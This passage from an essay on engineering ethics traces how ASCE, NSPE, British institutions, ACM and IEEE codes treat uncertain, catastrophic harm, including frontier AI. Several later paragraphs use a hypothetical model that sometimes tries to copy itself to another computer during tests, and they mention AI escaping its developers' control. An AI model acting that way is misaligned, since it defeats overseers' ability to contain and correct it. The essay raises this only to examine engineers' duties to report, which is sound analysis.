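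ASCE's more practical advice relied on the law. The environmental protection item in its *Guidelines for Professional Conduct for Civil Engineers* (2008) required members to comply with the letter and spirit of environmental laws and to notify their employer of any infraction. Twelve years after the amendment, the item did not mention sustainable development. Relying on the law is understandable, because an engineer can look up a discharge limit, but it leaves out any harm that legislators have not yet addressed.

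References to future generations had meanwhile almost disappeared. The 1984 draft named them explicitly, the 1994 draft referred to long-term human needs, and the 1996 definition mentioned only "future development". In 2009 ASCE adopted another definition, about improving the quality of life "for all of the society" while keeping the remaining natural resources available. Nobody seems to have objected to protecting future people. But each redraft made the duty more acceptable to current members, and future generations, whom it was partly meant to protect, had no say in the wording.

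### NSPE's clause and its retreat

NSPE acted later than ASCE and then softened the requirement. In January 2006 its board added a section under which engineers "shall strive to adhere to the principles of sustainable development" to protect the environment for future generations. NSPE's *Code of Ethics for Engineers* (2006) includes this wording, with ASCE's 1996 definition of sustainable development in a footnote. In July 2007 NSPE's House of Delegates replaced "shall strive" with "are encouraged".

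NSPE started with a qualified duty and gave it up within eighteen months, but its later accounts obscure the change. Its 2026 history describes the 2006 language as "encouraging" sustainable development, and a 2023 Board of Ethical Review opinion dates the whole provision to 2007.

The delegates do not seem to have singled out the environment. NSPE's record of amendments shows that they also changed "shall", the wording in 2006, to "are encouraged" in the provisions on taking part in civic affairs and on extending public knowledge of engineering. They did not change a neighbouring rule that engineers "shall not" complete, sign or seal plans that fail to meet applicable standards. They seem to have been separating good works from duties that a member could clearly break, although the record gives no reason. NSPE's separate policy statement is firmer than the code it refers to, since it states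 that professional engineers "should adhere" to the principles.

Other American societies' codes varied in how strongly they worded this duty. According to NCEES's *Summary of US Engineering Societies’ Codes of Ethics* (2019), mechanical engineers "shall consider" environmental impact and sustainable development, while the IEEE and the American Nuclear Society used "strive to comply". The chemical engineers' code required members to "protect the environment" without qualification. Under one of the mechanical engineers' guidelines, their canon on public safety applied instead when an environmental impact was a "clear threat" to public health or safety.

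The summary has no sustainability entry for NCEES's own model rules, on which many states base their licensing rules. Bowman (2023) points out in *Sustainability and the PE's Obligations* that many state boards have incorporated most or all of the NSPE code, so the clause may apply to some licensed engineers through their boards' rules. But a board would struggle to discipline someone for failing to do what the code only encourages.

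Bowman, then NSPE's senior director for ethics, also conceded that sustainability "can feel like something squishy". One suggestion was to treat it as a wider calculation of a project's total cost. An engineer would ask where the construction energy comes from, whether an existing building could be reused, and what will happen to the demolition waste. Engineers can answer such questions, and the questions would have given ASCE's critics more concrete guidance than the definition did.

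### What "encouraged" means in practice

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review has had to apply the clause to cases. Its opinions are guidance and impose no discipline, but they are the best evidence of what the clause requires.

NSPE's *Sustainable Development*, case 07-6, was the first. A developer hoped to build a condominium next to a protected wetland and hired an environmental engineering firm to analyse the land. One of the firm's biologists thought the project could harm a bird species that regulators already classed as threatened. The engineer in charge mentioned this to the developer but left it out of the written report for the public authority considering the proposal.

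The Board found the omission unethical. It cited the new clause, but the strongest support came from an older rule that engineers "shall include all relevant and pertinent information" in professional reports, so the Board would probably have reached the same finding without the clause. In its 2023 opinion, the Board treated the clause as a bigger change. It contrasted this result with case 05-4, in which it had excused an engineer who did not volunteer that a development might increase traffic, noise and air pollution. But the facts also differed, because a threatened species has an official status and most people already expect a new development to bring traffic.

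The Board also distinguished the biologist's opinion from a guess. In an earlier case, a civil engineer hired to look for damaged pavement on a bridge had noticed an apparent defect in a wall that a police car had recently crashed through, killing the officer. The engineer suspected that the defect had contributed, but he had only looked at the wall and apparently had no structural expertise. The Board called his view "surmise and speculation". It concluded that he was right to tell his client and keep his notes, but that putting the suspicion in his final report would have been improper. He still had to check that the public agency followed up.

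Under this approach, an engineer can raise an untested worry with a client but needs a competent assessment before putting it in a formal report. This is sensible for a bridge wall, which a structural engineer can inspect, but less helpful for a speculative harm that qualified people have examined and still disagree about.

In NSPE's Case 22-10, *Sustainability-Lawn Irrigation System Design* (2023), an engineering intern named Wasser refuses to design a traditional irrigation system for a resort golf course in the semi-arid American Southwest. He cites NSPE's clause on sustainable development and a study indicating that the system would lower the water table. The Board found that nothing obliged Wasser to refuse, because engineers "shall" act as faithful agents of their employers but are only "encouraged" to follow sustainable development. It called his refusal permissible "but extreme" and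 added that refusing had probably cost him his job.

The Board thought Wasser should have offered the client greener options, such as reusing rainwater. If the client still insisted on the traditional system, which was legal, he and his firm had to complete it. This is reasonable advice about a golf course, but it also shows how little the clause protects an engineer who takes it seriously, even one who can cite a study.

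### The flood wall

The Board's more recent opinion, case 24-5, is closer to the problem of catastrophic harm, because the danger was serious but unlikely. NSPE's *PE Matters* listed it as newly available in September 2025. In NSPE's *Sustainable Development and Resilient Infrastructure*, a city hires Engineer K to design flood defences for a growing urban area. K identifies two workable designs, a concrete floodwall and restored wetlands. The floodwall would be fairly cheap and protect the area immediately, but it might need major repairs within 15 years and could not be expanded. The wetlands could grow as the risk increased, but they would cost far more and take several years to work fully.

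K then discovers that the wall could divert water into a nearby underserved community, but only in an unlikely, very large flood, particularly one that exceeded what the wall was designed for. K presents all of this to the city council. The council decides not to address the danger because that would cause further delay and such a flood is improbable. It approves the wall, and K goes on to design it.

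The Board found that K had been right to present both designs and was now "ethically obligated" to continue with the wall. It recommended creative thinking at the design stage, such as combining the wall with sustainable measures in the neighbourhood at risk. But it said K had to respect the council's decision because the officials were accountable to voters. The Board also warned that trying to influence the award of a public contract would break the code, although the rule it cited is about contributions, gifts and commissions.

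The result on sustainability is unsurprising given the word "encouraged", but the Board's omission of another NSPE rule is more troubling. That rule requires an overruled engineer to notify the appropriate authority when life or property is in danger. Water diverted into people's homes endangers both, yet the Board neither cited the rule nor explained why it did not apply. It may have thought that the council was the appropriate authority and already knew, or that K had described a risk without formally advising against the wall. It may also have considered the flood too unlikely to count, but the case gives no probability, so later engineers cannot tell how likely a harm must be for the rule to apply.

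The Board's best reason for deferring to the client was that voters could remove the council. That reason would not apply to a private company deciding whether to release an AI system.

### ASCE's 2020 code

ASCE's complete rewrite of its code removed the word "strive". According to *21st Century Ethics* (Gonzales, 2021), an eight-person committee and a consultant spent two years on the rewrite, twice as long as planned. Under the new code, engineers "adhere to the principles of sustainable development", consider and balance the societal, environmental and economic impacts of their work, mitigate adverse effects, and use resources wisely. ASCE (2021) calls this "much more prescriptive" than the old canon.

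In its 2020 code, ASCE ranked the natural and built environment second among five stakeholders, two places above clients and employers. The society conceded that putting clients so low might seem startling. Critics in 1984 had thought it inappropriate to rank conservation above the client.

| Text | Verb | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| ASCE guideline, 1976 | "should be committed to" | Yes |
| ASCE canon 8, 1984 | "shall perform services in such manner as to husband" | No |
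| ASCE canon 8, 1994 | "shall perform services that help sustain" | No |
| ASCE canon 1, 1996 | "shall strive to comply with" | Yes |
| NSPE, 2006 | "shall strive to adhere to" | Yes |
| NSPE, 2007 | "are encouraged to adhere to" | Yes |
| ASCE, 2020 | "adhere to" | Yes |

The verb in ASCE's duty is now stronger than ever, but the drafters removed some of what used to support the duty. The old guideline required engineers to warn clients who ignored the principles of sustainable development. In the current code, the duty to warn after being overruled covers only dangers to public health, safety and welfare, though engineers still have a more general duty to tell clients about risks. The duty to report misconduct to outside authorities has the same limit. The code no longer defines sustainable development and still doesn't list its principles. An engineer who weighed the environmental damage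 and chose the cheaper design could plausibly claim to have done the balancing that the code requires.

A footnote also states that the code "does not establish a standard of care". This belatedly addresses the concerns of members who feared lawsuits in 1984, although a court might not treat it as binding. On future generations, the code requires engineers to consider society's "current and anticipated needs". The only people it describes as "future" are future engineers, who are to receive mentoring.

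### Has anyone been disciplined?

There appears to be no public record of ASCE or NSPE disciplining a member under any of these clauses, though that does not prove it has never happened. ASCE can issue a letter of admonition, suspend a member or expel one, and it may publish the action without the member's name (Hoke, 2008).

The procedure makes such a case unlikely, however. ASCE's Committee on Professional Conduct first decides whether the facts in a complaint, if proven, could amount to a violation. It then investigates, and the Executive Committee holds a hearing on any recommended penalty unless the member waives the hearing. Expulsion also requires the votes of three-quarters of the full board. Under the 1996 wording, a complainant would have had to allege facts showing that an engineer had not tried to be sustainable, and almost any engineer could point to some effort.

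Few complaints of any kind get that far. According to Hoke (2011), the committee handled about ten complaints a year, in a society of some 144,000 members, and only half merited discipline. That is roughly one sanction a year for every 29,000 members. With so few cases, the absence of one about sustainability is weak evidence of how well members behave.

The committee mostly relies on complaints. Hoke (2023) describes a member who had pleaded guilty to federal offences over illegal payments to a county commissioner, who had steered a multimillion-dollar transport project to the member's firm. ASCE did not review his conduct until about twenty years later, when a section officer happened to notice his name on a mailing list. The committee found that he had violated the code but took no formal action, because the case was so old and he had retired. A guilty plea reported in the newspapers escaped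 ASCE's attention for two decades, so a failure to consider future generations has little chance of being noticed.

Members must now report violations to ASCE under the code itself, as they already had to under its bylaws. But they still have to recognise a violation when they see one. The revisions of 1976 to 2020 suggest seven limits on any duty about distant or uncertain harm:

1. A weaker verb makes a clause easier to adopt and harder to enforce. A member can break "shall strive" only by making no real effort, and can hardly break "are encouraged" at all.
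2. A duty to follow "principles" is too vague to apply unless the code, or guidance under it, lists them.
3. Engineers can be responsible for what they knew or could have asked a qualified person, but not for forecasts that nobody is competent to make.
4. In practice the duty has amounted to informing the client. If the client lawfully goes ahead, NSPE's Board expects the engineer to do the work.
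5. Members will resist a clause that a court might use against them, and a disclaimer may not fully protect them.
6. People who are not yet born tend to drop out of the wording, because nobody speaks for them when members comment on a draft.
7. Without a complaint and some evidence of a breach, a professional body is unlikely to act.

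## What do today's codes already say about AI and about uncertain, serious harm?

Britain's national statement of engineering ethics gained a fifth principle in February 2026, which names AI and calls for precaution against serious or irreversible harm. This comes close to a duty about catastrophic AI harm, but the principle is not enforceable by itself, and the institutions that discipline engineers have taken it up unevenly. Computing societies have older clauses that in some ways suit AI better. Much of the recent guidance is about engineers who use AI in their work rather than engineers who build it.

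### The British statement of 2026

The Royal Academy of Engineering and Engineering Council's *Statement of ethical principles for the engineering profession* (2026) replaced a 2017 version that had four principles. Its new principle makes engineers "stewards of technology" who take account of long-term and intergenerational effects. Engineering Council (2026) linked this principle to fast-moving technological change and the potentially transformative effects of AI. In *Technology stewardship and structural engineering* (2026), a commentary from the Institution of Structural Engineers, Natasha McCarthy of the Royal Academy explains that stewardship includes considering the effects of technology at scale and the kinds of future it could create or leave behind.

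The principle lists six commitments, all subject to the words "as far as is reasonably practicable". One is that engineers "consider fully the risks and ethical implications" of emerging technologies such as AI. This commitment only requires engineers to think, so an engineer who considered the risks at length and then helped to release a dangerous system would have complied with it.

Another commitment requires engineers to anticipate wider consequences and possible misuse, and to "apply precaution proportionately where potential harms are serious or irreversible". Because it mentions misuse, it covers people who use AI to cause harm as well as accidents. The harms need only be "potential", so it applies without proof that they will happen. The Statement does not define "serious" or specify whether precaution should be proportionate to the probability of the harm, its severity or the cost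 of preventing it.

The phrase "reasonably practicable" protects engineers from impossible demands, such as expecting a junior tester to redesign a company's whole safety programme. But a company in a close race with a rival could also use it to argue that a three-month delay was not practicable, and the Statement does not explain how to judge that claim.

The duty to future generations predates the fifth principle. The 2017 version, which the Engineering Council reproduces on its website, already included a duty to minimise adverse effects "for their own and succeeding generations". In 2026 this became a duty to "avoid shifting risks or burdens" to future generations, distant places or supply chains. The new wording fits buried waste better than an AI disaster. A company that buries a leaking drum passes its problem to people who will live there later, but an AI system that killed people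 next year would harm the present generation first, without anyone having shifted the risk. The principle's opening reference to intergenerational effects is broad enough to cover both cases.

The British wording no longer ranks health and safety above other priorities. In 2017 engineers had to "hold paramount the health and safety of others". Now they make it "a leading priority", which can rank equally with others. ASCE also dropped "hold paramount", in 2020, but kept the ranking by replacing it with "first and foremost". If an AI developer argued that a model's medical benefits justified a risk to the public, an engineer would have had a firmer answer under the 2017 British text.

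The new text also drops the older instruction to "quantify" risks and only has engineers "assess and manage" them. The drafters may not have had AI in mind, but the change makes the code easier to apply to speculative harm, because an engineer can assess a danger without a credible number for it.

The most usable commitment for AI may be in the fourth principle, on communication, rather than the fifth. Under it, engineers "acknowledge and communicate uncertainty, limits of evidence, and unknowns". If a developer's testers could not rule out that a model would help someone make a weapon, and an engineer left this out of the safety report, a disciplinary panel could compare the report with the test results. The panel would find it much harder to decide whether the company's precautions had been proportionate.

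The Royal Academy of Engineering and Engineering Council end by saying that the principles are not rules, and that some ethical issues are beyond individual engineers and need "open dialogue across disciplines and society". This is true of AI catastrophe, since no single engineer should decide what risks the world takes. But it also gives an engineer a respectable reason to leave the matter to somebody else. The two bodies have set up a working group under John McDermid, a professor of safety at the University of York, to build on the principles, so more detailed guidance may follow.

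### How much of it becomes enforceable through ICE

The Institution of Civil Engineers changed its code on 24 March 2026, a month after the Statement appeared, and announced the changes on 17 April. The code has six rules, each with guidance notes (ICE, 2026). Members must comply with the rules and follow the guidance as far as the law allows, and an act that departs from the guidance "is likely to breach one or more of the Rules".

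Rule 3 of ICE's code requires members to have "full regard for the public interest", particularly for health and safety and the wellbeing of future generations. This makes regard for future people part of an enforceable rule, whereas ASCE's code had dropped almost all mention of them by 2020. "Full regard" is weaker than "paramount" because it does not settle what a member should do when the public interest conflicts with a client's. Rule 4 requires the same full regard for the environment, which ICE (2026) says puts the environment on a par with health and safety for the first time.

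The Statement's precaution clause does not appear in the rules or the guidance. The only link is a sentence in the introduction, under which members "should demonstrate a commitment to upholding" the current Statement. A member could do that without taking any particular precaution on a given project. A departure from the guidance notes is presumed to breach a rule, but that presumption does not obviously apply to this sentence, which is outside the notes. ICE describes its review as aligning with "the spirit of" the Statement, which seems accurate.

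Some of the substance of precaution does get into the guidance under Rule 3:

- Members must take all reasonable steps to protect the public, which may mean doing more than the law and industry best practice require.
- They must innovate responsibly and minimise risk, and should pay "particular attention to unknowns" and to the chance that new technologies will not perform as expected.
- They should keep up with emerging risks, as far as is reasonable, and maintain a record of them.
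- They should not increase anyone's health, safety or welfare risks in pursuit of commercial competitiveness.

The note on competitiveness could matter a great deal in AI. Suppose an ICE member working for an AI developer agreed to cut safety testing from eight weeks to two because a rival was about to release a similar model. A panel would have to decide whether the cut increased the risk, but it would not need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The case would resemble many other engineering cases in which somebody skipped a check to save time.

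The note on unknowns is of limited help because it focuses on technologies that fail to perform as expected, such as a new kind of concrete that cracks. A powerful AI model could be dangerous while performing as expected, for instance by giving competent help to someone who wants to attack a water system. A complaint about that would have to rely on the general duty to take all reasonable steps, and civil engineers have no settled view of what those steps are for an AI model.

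IStructE's *Code of Conduct* ties structural engineers more strictly to the Statement, requiring members to "comply with" it, not merely to demonstrate a commitment. However, the institution says in its commentary that members "should subscribe" to the Statement and must "abide by" the more prescriptive code. A member charged with insufficient precaution would surely quote the commentary in defence, and add that nobody can comply with a document whose authors say it is not a rule.

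### Using AI and building it

ICE mentions AI by name in several guidance notes. Members must disclose how much they use it, understand its limitations when interpreting its data, and pay particular attention to AI-assisted work by people they supervise. They must make sure any use is justified, proportionate to risk and in the public interest, with clear benefits over the alternatives. They cannot delegate accountability to it. ICE describes the guidance as being about integrity and accountability "when using such tools".

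An engineer who uses AI to design a beam remains responsible for the beam. If the software leaves out a load, a competent engineer can find the mistake by checking the calculation, so existing duties of competence, supervision and honesty apply with little change. But an engineer who builds a powerful AI model makes something that strangers will use for purposes the engineer never sees. The engineer cannot check every output, and doing so would not help much if the danger were that the model might act outside its developers' control.

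NSPE's Board of Ethical Review addressed AI, the easier of the two subjects, in case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. Engineer A, a licensed environmental engineer, had relied on a now-retired mentor to review draft reports. Client W wanted a report on a groundwater contaminant and designs for infrastructure changes at the site. Engineer A used AI software to draft the report and an unfamiliar AI drafting tool to prepare the designs.

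Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases, but gave the designs only a cursory review. The client found that the designs had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

The Board accepted the use of AI to write the report, but found that Engineer A had acted unethically by uploading the client's private information without permission and by leaving out technical citations. It judged the designs more severely, finding that Engineer A had failed to keep "responsible charge", which means active involvement in the engineering from conception to completion. The Board held that AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work, and compared AI to an engineering intern, whose suggestions a supervisor should challenge and understand before accepting.

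The Board was less clear about disclosure. It said in its discussion that AI shaped the work enough to warrant disclosure under the rule on giving credit, but it concluded that there was no obligation to tell the client unless the contract required it. ICE's guidance, by contrast, makes disclosure mandatory.

In case 24-2, the Board treated AI as the latest in a series of design tools. It relied on a 1990 case about computer-aided drafting and a 1998 case about a CD-ROM advertised as letting anyone design a highway with a few clicks. In both, NSPE insisted that technology must not replace engineering judgment. That principle works for a drainage plan because the engineer can use their own judgment to check it. It gives little guidance to someone deciding whether to train or release a more capable model, a decision that case 24-2 does not address.

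Some projects combine both activities. An engineer who installs an AI system to control a dam's gates uses a developer's model but also builds something the public depends on. ICE's test for using AI works well there because the engineer can compare the system with human operators or simpler software and ask whether its benefits justify the risk.

### Have IET and BCS followed?

Few civil engineers train AI models. In Britain, AI developers are more likely to belong to the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) or BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT (formerly the British Computer Society). The two bodies have responded very differently to the new Statement, although neither seems to have rewritten its code because of it.

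IET's *Rules of Conduct* took effect in July 2024, before the fifth principle existed, and do not mention AI. But Rule 2 says members "shall observe the provisions of the current Statement of Ethical Principles", and the word "current" appears to bring in each new version automatically. Breaching the rules counts as improper conduct, for which IET can suspend or expel a member. On a literal reading, IET members have therefore had an enforceable duty of proportionate precaution about AI since February 2026.

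ASCE's members argued for twenty years over every word about the environment, whereas IET's members acquired a precaution duty through a cross-reference. Cross-referencing is an efficient way to update a code, but a panel might hesitate to expel someone under a text written as guidance. It could reasonably read the duty to "observe" the principles as a duty to take them seriously, and discipline only members who had ignored them altogether.

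IET's own rules also apply to AI developers, even without the Statement. Rule 14 requires members to take "all reasonable care to limit any danger of death, injury or ill health" that may result from their work and its products, and a trained model is a product of its developers' work. However, lawful work on equipment intended for a nation's defence does not infringe Rule 14. An engineer building a lawful autonomous weapon would be exempt from Rule 14 but apparently not from Rule 2, which has no exception for defence.

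If someone rejects a member's professional advice, Rule 9 requires the member to take all reasonable steps to make that person aware of the danger and, in appropriate cases, to inform the person's employer. Under Rule 10, members should report dangers to their own employers. Neither rule mentions regulators or the public. The Statement calls on engineers to report "irresponsible or unsafe practice, whether within the workplace or outside", but "outside" could describe either where the practice occurs or where the report should go.

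BCS (2022) requires members to have "due regard" for public health, the environment, and other people's privacy, security and wellbeing. The American canons of 1946 used the same phrase, and it does not put the public first in either code. The BCS code does not mention AI, precaution or future generations. The BCS website still listed the same duties in September 2026.

Some of the BCS duties would still apply to an AI developer. Members must avoid injuring others through negligent action or inaction, and must not misrepresent or withhold information about how a product performs, unless they are legally bound to keep it confidential. The appendix tells anyone leading a "first of kind" project to use peer review where appropriate. That is good advice for a new type of AI model, and probably the closest BCS comes to addressing unprecedented risk. A member whose professional judgment conflicts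 with an employer's instructions must "indicate the likely risks and consequences", a duty that again resembles the 1946 canons.

BCS has a process that could close the gap. The 2024 terms of reference for a BCS working group provide for a yearly review of the code and its alignment with the Statement. They summarise the Statement as covering integrity, honesty, competence and leadership, which leaves out the 2017 principle on the law, safety and the public interest. The summary also predates the principle on the future of technology. The Engineering Council sets requirements meant to keep the codes of its licensed institutions consistent with the Statement. If the review works as planned, BCS will eventually have to decide what to do about the fifth principle.

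### What ACM wrote in 2018

ACM addressed machine learning eight years before the British engineers named AI. ACM (2018) describes the public good as "the paramount consideration" in computing. Cherri Pancake, ACM's president at the time, called the code "a contract among ourselves as professionals", much as Luegenbiehl and Davis would. The code consists of principles with explanatory guidelines, mostly using "should".

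Principle 1.2, on avoiding harm, requires professionals to report any sign of risks in a system that could lead to harm. If their leaders do nothing, they may need to blow the whistle. Under the principle, professionals should first assess the situation carefully, because capricious or misguided reporting can itself be harmful.

ACM widened this duty while drafting it. According to ACM's comparison of two drafts, the earlier one applied only "at work" and to risks of "serious personal or social harm", and the next removed both limits. A professional therefore doesn't have to show that a suspected AI danger would be serious before reporting it. But a duty that covers every sign of any harm gives no special weight to catastrophe. Because almost all software shows signs that something might go wrong, professionals still have to decide which signs matter, and the code no longer gives them severity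 as a criterion.

Principle 2.5 comes closest to addressing speculative harm. Under it, professionals should take "extraordinary care" to identify and mitigate risks in machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it. They "must" report any issue that might result in major risk to the appropriate parties, whom the code does not identify.

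This duty directly addresses disputed probabilities, because it applies when the risk cannot be predicted. It is also fairly easy to satisfy. A company can release an unpredictable system as long as someone keeps reassessing it, and the code does not state who should do so or what result would require the company to withdraw the system. Reassessment works for harms that build up gradually, such as a lending model that becomes less accurate as the economy changes. It would be too late for a disaster on the first day or during testing before release, where only the general demand for extraordinary care would help.

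Principle 2.9 of the ACM code, on security, says that not implementing a system may be the best option where misuse or harm is "predictable or unavoidable". This advice does not cover speculative harms, which experts do not agree are predictable or unavoidable.

One of the booklet's fictional cases shows how ACM's ethics committee would handle an uncertain risk. Quinn, a member of a medical research team, has built a tool that links anonymised genetic tests, clinical diagnoses and social media posts. Quinn wants to publish the source code so that others can look for bugs. The committee objects that publication would create "unpredictable risks", because outsiders might combine the data with other collections and identify the patients. It advises Quinn to consult the ethics review board and consider sharing the code only on request and under restricted terms.

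A developer deciding whether to publish an AI model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, faces a similar choice. The committee's approach would favour limited access over full release or abandoning the project. In Quinn's case, though, researchers already know that linked data can reveal people's identities, so Quinn knows what sort of harm to look for, even without knowing which collection might expose the patients. That makes it much easier to choose a precaution.

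Principle 3.7 addresses the lack of standards that made Robert Lund's decision about the Challenger launch so difficult. It gives leaders extra responsibility for systems that become part of society's infrastructure, including a duty to monitor how society uses them. It adds that where no suitable standards of care exist, computing professionals "have a duty to ensure they are developed". This may be the most useful sentence for frontier AI in any current code, because it treats the lack of a standard as a reason to create one. The NSPE rule on approving documents, by contrast, relies on existing standards. However, one employee cannot create a standard alone, and the duty appears in a principle about systems that are already widely used.

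### Later versions and IEEE

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, adopted its own version of the ACM code in January 2019. The AAAI code mostly replaces "computing professionals" with "AI professionals" and keeps the passages on extraordinary care, unpredictable risk and missing standards. AAAI may suspend or expel a member who violates it. The code addresses AI researchers and "anyone who uses AI technology in an impactful way", so it does not separate builders from users either.

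AAAI, AI's own scientific society, changed the substance of ACM's code in places. On privacy, for example, it replaced the requirement to use personal information only for legitimate ends with a requirement to comply with the law. It could also have added a clause about catastrophic harm, but it left ACM's general language on risk as it was.

The IEEE code, as revised in June 2020, has only one provision on AI, which is about improving public understanding of emerging technologies, "including intelligent systems" (IEEE, 2020). Its general duty to disclose dangers promptly matters more for developers, though it does not mention AI.

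Neither ACM nor IEEE appears to have revised its code since, though changes in AI have given both plenty of reason to. IEEE has put effort into education instead. In July 2026, its Society on Social Implications of Technology invited IEEE societies and local sections to hold events that September on subjects including AI and quantum computing. The invitation, *Announcing IEEE Ethics Week 2026* (2026), mentions reinforcing existing standards of conduct but no new duty.

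### Which clauses reach the builders?

The table separates clauses about using AI as a tool from clauses that would apply to an engineer building a powerful model.

| Code and clause | Using AI? | Building powerful AI? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Academy of Engineering and Engineering Council, principle 5: proportionate precaution | Yes | Yes, with AI named | Principle, "not rules" |
| ICE Rule 3: public interest and future generations | Yes | Yes, in general terms | Rule |
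| ICE guidance on AI | Yes | No | Guidance; departure likely to breach a rule |
| IStructE: comply with the Statement | Yes | Yes | Requirement of the code |
| IET Rule 2: observe the current Statement | Yes | Yes | Rule |
| IET Rule 14: reasonable care over products | Yes | Yes, except lawful defence work | Rule |
| BCS: due regard for public health and wellbeing | Yes | Yes, in general terms | Rule |
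| ACM 1.2: report signs of system risks | Yes | Yes, in general terms | Principle with guidelines |
| ACM 2.5: extraordinary care, reassessment | Yes, when evaluating a system | Yes, with machine learning named | Principle with guidelines |
| ACM 3.7: develop missing standards | No | Yes, once society depends on the system | Principle with guidelines |
| AAAI 2.5 and 3.7 | As for ACM | As for ACM | Principle with guidelines |
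| IEEE: disclose dangers promptly | Yes | Yes, in general terms | Members' pledge |
| NSPE case 24-2 | Yes | No | Advisory opinion |

The clauses most relevant to powerful AI are mostly principles, while the firmest rules are general duties that were not written for it. The main exception is IET's Rule 2, which makes a specific principle binding on members. General duties still have some use, but engineers have no past cases to show what those duties require of someone building a frontier model.

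Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer is testing a model just before release. In a few tests out of thousands, the model tries to copy itself to another computer. The company's experts disagree about whether this is a warning of something worse or an oddity of the test, and the managers decide to release the model on schedule.

An IEEE member would have to disclose the result promptly if it might endanger the public. An ACM member should report it and could accept the release if the company kept reassessing the risk. ACM also lets professionals use their own ethical judgment to decide whether to work on an assignment. An IET member would have to make sure the managers understood the danger and, as far as reasonably practicable, take proportionate precautions. A BCS member would have to point out the likely consequences. An engineer who belonged to all four societies would have a clear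 duty to report the result to the company, but no clear duty to stop working on the release.

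## How likely must a harm be before an engineer has a duty to act?

Engineering codes generally don't specify how probable a harm must be before an engineer has a duty to act. For example, the rule on overruled engineers in NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* applies in "circumstances that endanger life or property", and engineers have to judge how much danger that means. This rarely matters for a cracked beam, because any competent engineer would call it dangerous. But estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe differ so widely that, under the same rule, one engineer might have a duty to stop work while a colleague had none.

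Writers on engineering ethics have mostly relied on foreseeability, precaution, or the philosopher Richard De George's conditions for whistleblowing. All three are hard to apply when a harm has no precedent.

### Foreseeability

A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable engineer could have anticipated it. What counts as reasonable depends on the standard of care, and the American Council of Engineering Companies (ACEC, 2025) ties that standard to what engineers ordinarily do at the time.

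Engineers can foresee a disaster before one has happened. Nahom Gebre, an engineer and risk management attorney at the insurance firm Victor, told NSPE that complying with building codes may no longer be enough to meet the standard of care. The codes are based on historical data, and Gebre thinks it is reasonable to expect engineers to do more, given what scientists now know about the climate. ACEC explains that this is difficult because the climate is moving towards conditions that are unknown and unlikely to settle soon. But engineers at least know what a flood is, even though they have to predict how high the water will come and how often.

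Foreseeability therefore covers a new instance of a familiar harm much better than a new kind of harm. If an AI model has tried to copy itself to another computer during a test, its developers can foresee that the next version might try too. Experts dispute whether developers can foresee a model escaping their control and killing millions of people.

The appeal to ordinary practice has another weakness. Thousands of firms design buildings, and they have learned what to check from a long record of failures, but only a few companies train frontier models. If all of them skipped the same safety test, skipping it would be ordinary, and an engineer who went along could claim to have met the standard of care.

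NSPE's Board of Ethical Review also considers how imminent a danger is. In case 13-11, summarised by the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME 2023), an engineer reported that the fire alarms in an apartment building violated the local code, and the owner then put the repairs on hold. The engineer's obligations depended on a professional judgment of the risk, and if the danger was imminent, the engineer had to advise the client immediately. In another opinion, about a defective house design that a builder had repeated across a development, NSPE linked a "clear risk" to the public with a "clear duty to report". Both cases involve a defect that an engineer had already found, so they are little help when engineers cannot agree whether a defect exists.

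### De George's conditions

De George proposed a rule of thumb, quoted in Lee's *DeGeorge's Conditions*, for employees of large corporations considering going public about an unsafe product. Under this rule, going public is morally permitted if the harm is "serious and considerable", the employees have told their superiors, and they have exhausted the company's internal channels, including the board of directors.

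Going public becomes obligatory only if two further conditions hold. The employee must have documented evidence that would convince "a reasonable, impartial observer" that the employee is right and the company's policy is wrong. There must also be strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm. In some later summaries, a reasonable chance of success is enough to meet this second condition.

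Suppose an engineer has test logs in which a model occasionally tries to copy itself, and the company's directors have heard the engineer's warning but decided to release the model anyway. A catastrophe would be serious, but De George wrote of harm that "will be done by the product", and nobody can show that this harm will happen. On a generous reading of De George, the engineer may still go public. The engineer has no obligation to do so, because specialists who read the logs disagree about what they mean, and an impartial observer could hardly be certain.

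An engineer can meet De George's evidence condition more easily with a complaint about a broken procedure than with a prediction of disaster. Suppose the company promised to investigate every attempt at self-copying before a release, then skipped the investigation. The logs and the promise together would convince most observers that the company was wrong, and nobody would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

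The condition about success is harder to meet. Publicity about a car's dangerous fuel tank can lead to a recall, which removes the danger. Publicity about an AI model might stop its release without preventing the harm, if a rival were about to release something similar.

De George's standard of evidence protects companies from false alarms, but it can also excuse silence about real dangers. The engineers who opposed launching Challenger had almost no test data for temperatures below 40°F, and their managers disagreed with their reading of the evidence. An impartial observer that night might well have been unconvinced. Evidence is usually thin for a harm that has never happened, so a standard this strict will nearly always release engineers from a duty to warn the public about it.

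Michael Davis has proposed replacing De George's approach with one based on complicity. On this view, employees should disclose their organisation's wrongdoing if that is how they avoid taking part in it, whether or not disclosure prevents any harm. This removes the condition about success but not the problem of probability, because releasing a risky model is wrong only if the risk is unreasonable, and that depends partly on how large the risk is.

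### Precaution, and a limit on competence

The case for precaution is that by the time anyone has proof, it may be too late to act. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply this reasoning to the possibility that AI causes human extinction. They accept that scientists do not agree on the probability, but argue that governments still have a duty under international law to reduce the risk, because uncertainty does not justify postponing preventive measures when the consequences of delay could be irreversible. Unlike foreseeability and De George's conditions, precaution was meant for this sort of uncertainty. British engineers' national statement of ethics now includes a proportionate version of it.

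It is hard to decide when precaution should start. Druzin and colleagues rely on general agreement that the risk of an AI catastrophe is "non-zero", but so are far-fetched risks, such as a new lift controller somehow starting a war. They also cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. This is better evidence, but it doesn't show how likely the researchers thought such a catastrophe was. A respondent who put the chance at one in a thousand might have agreed that AI "could" cause one.

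Acting to prevent a catastrophe can also cause irreversible harm. If a company holds back a model that would help doctors find cancers earlier, some patients may die. A precautionary duty has to account for this, usually by requiring precautions proportionate to the danger, which again requires an estimate of the disputed probability.

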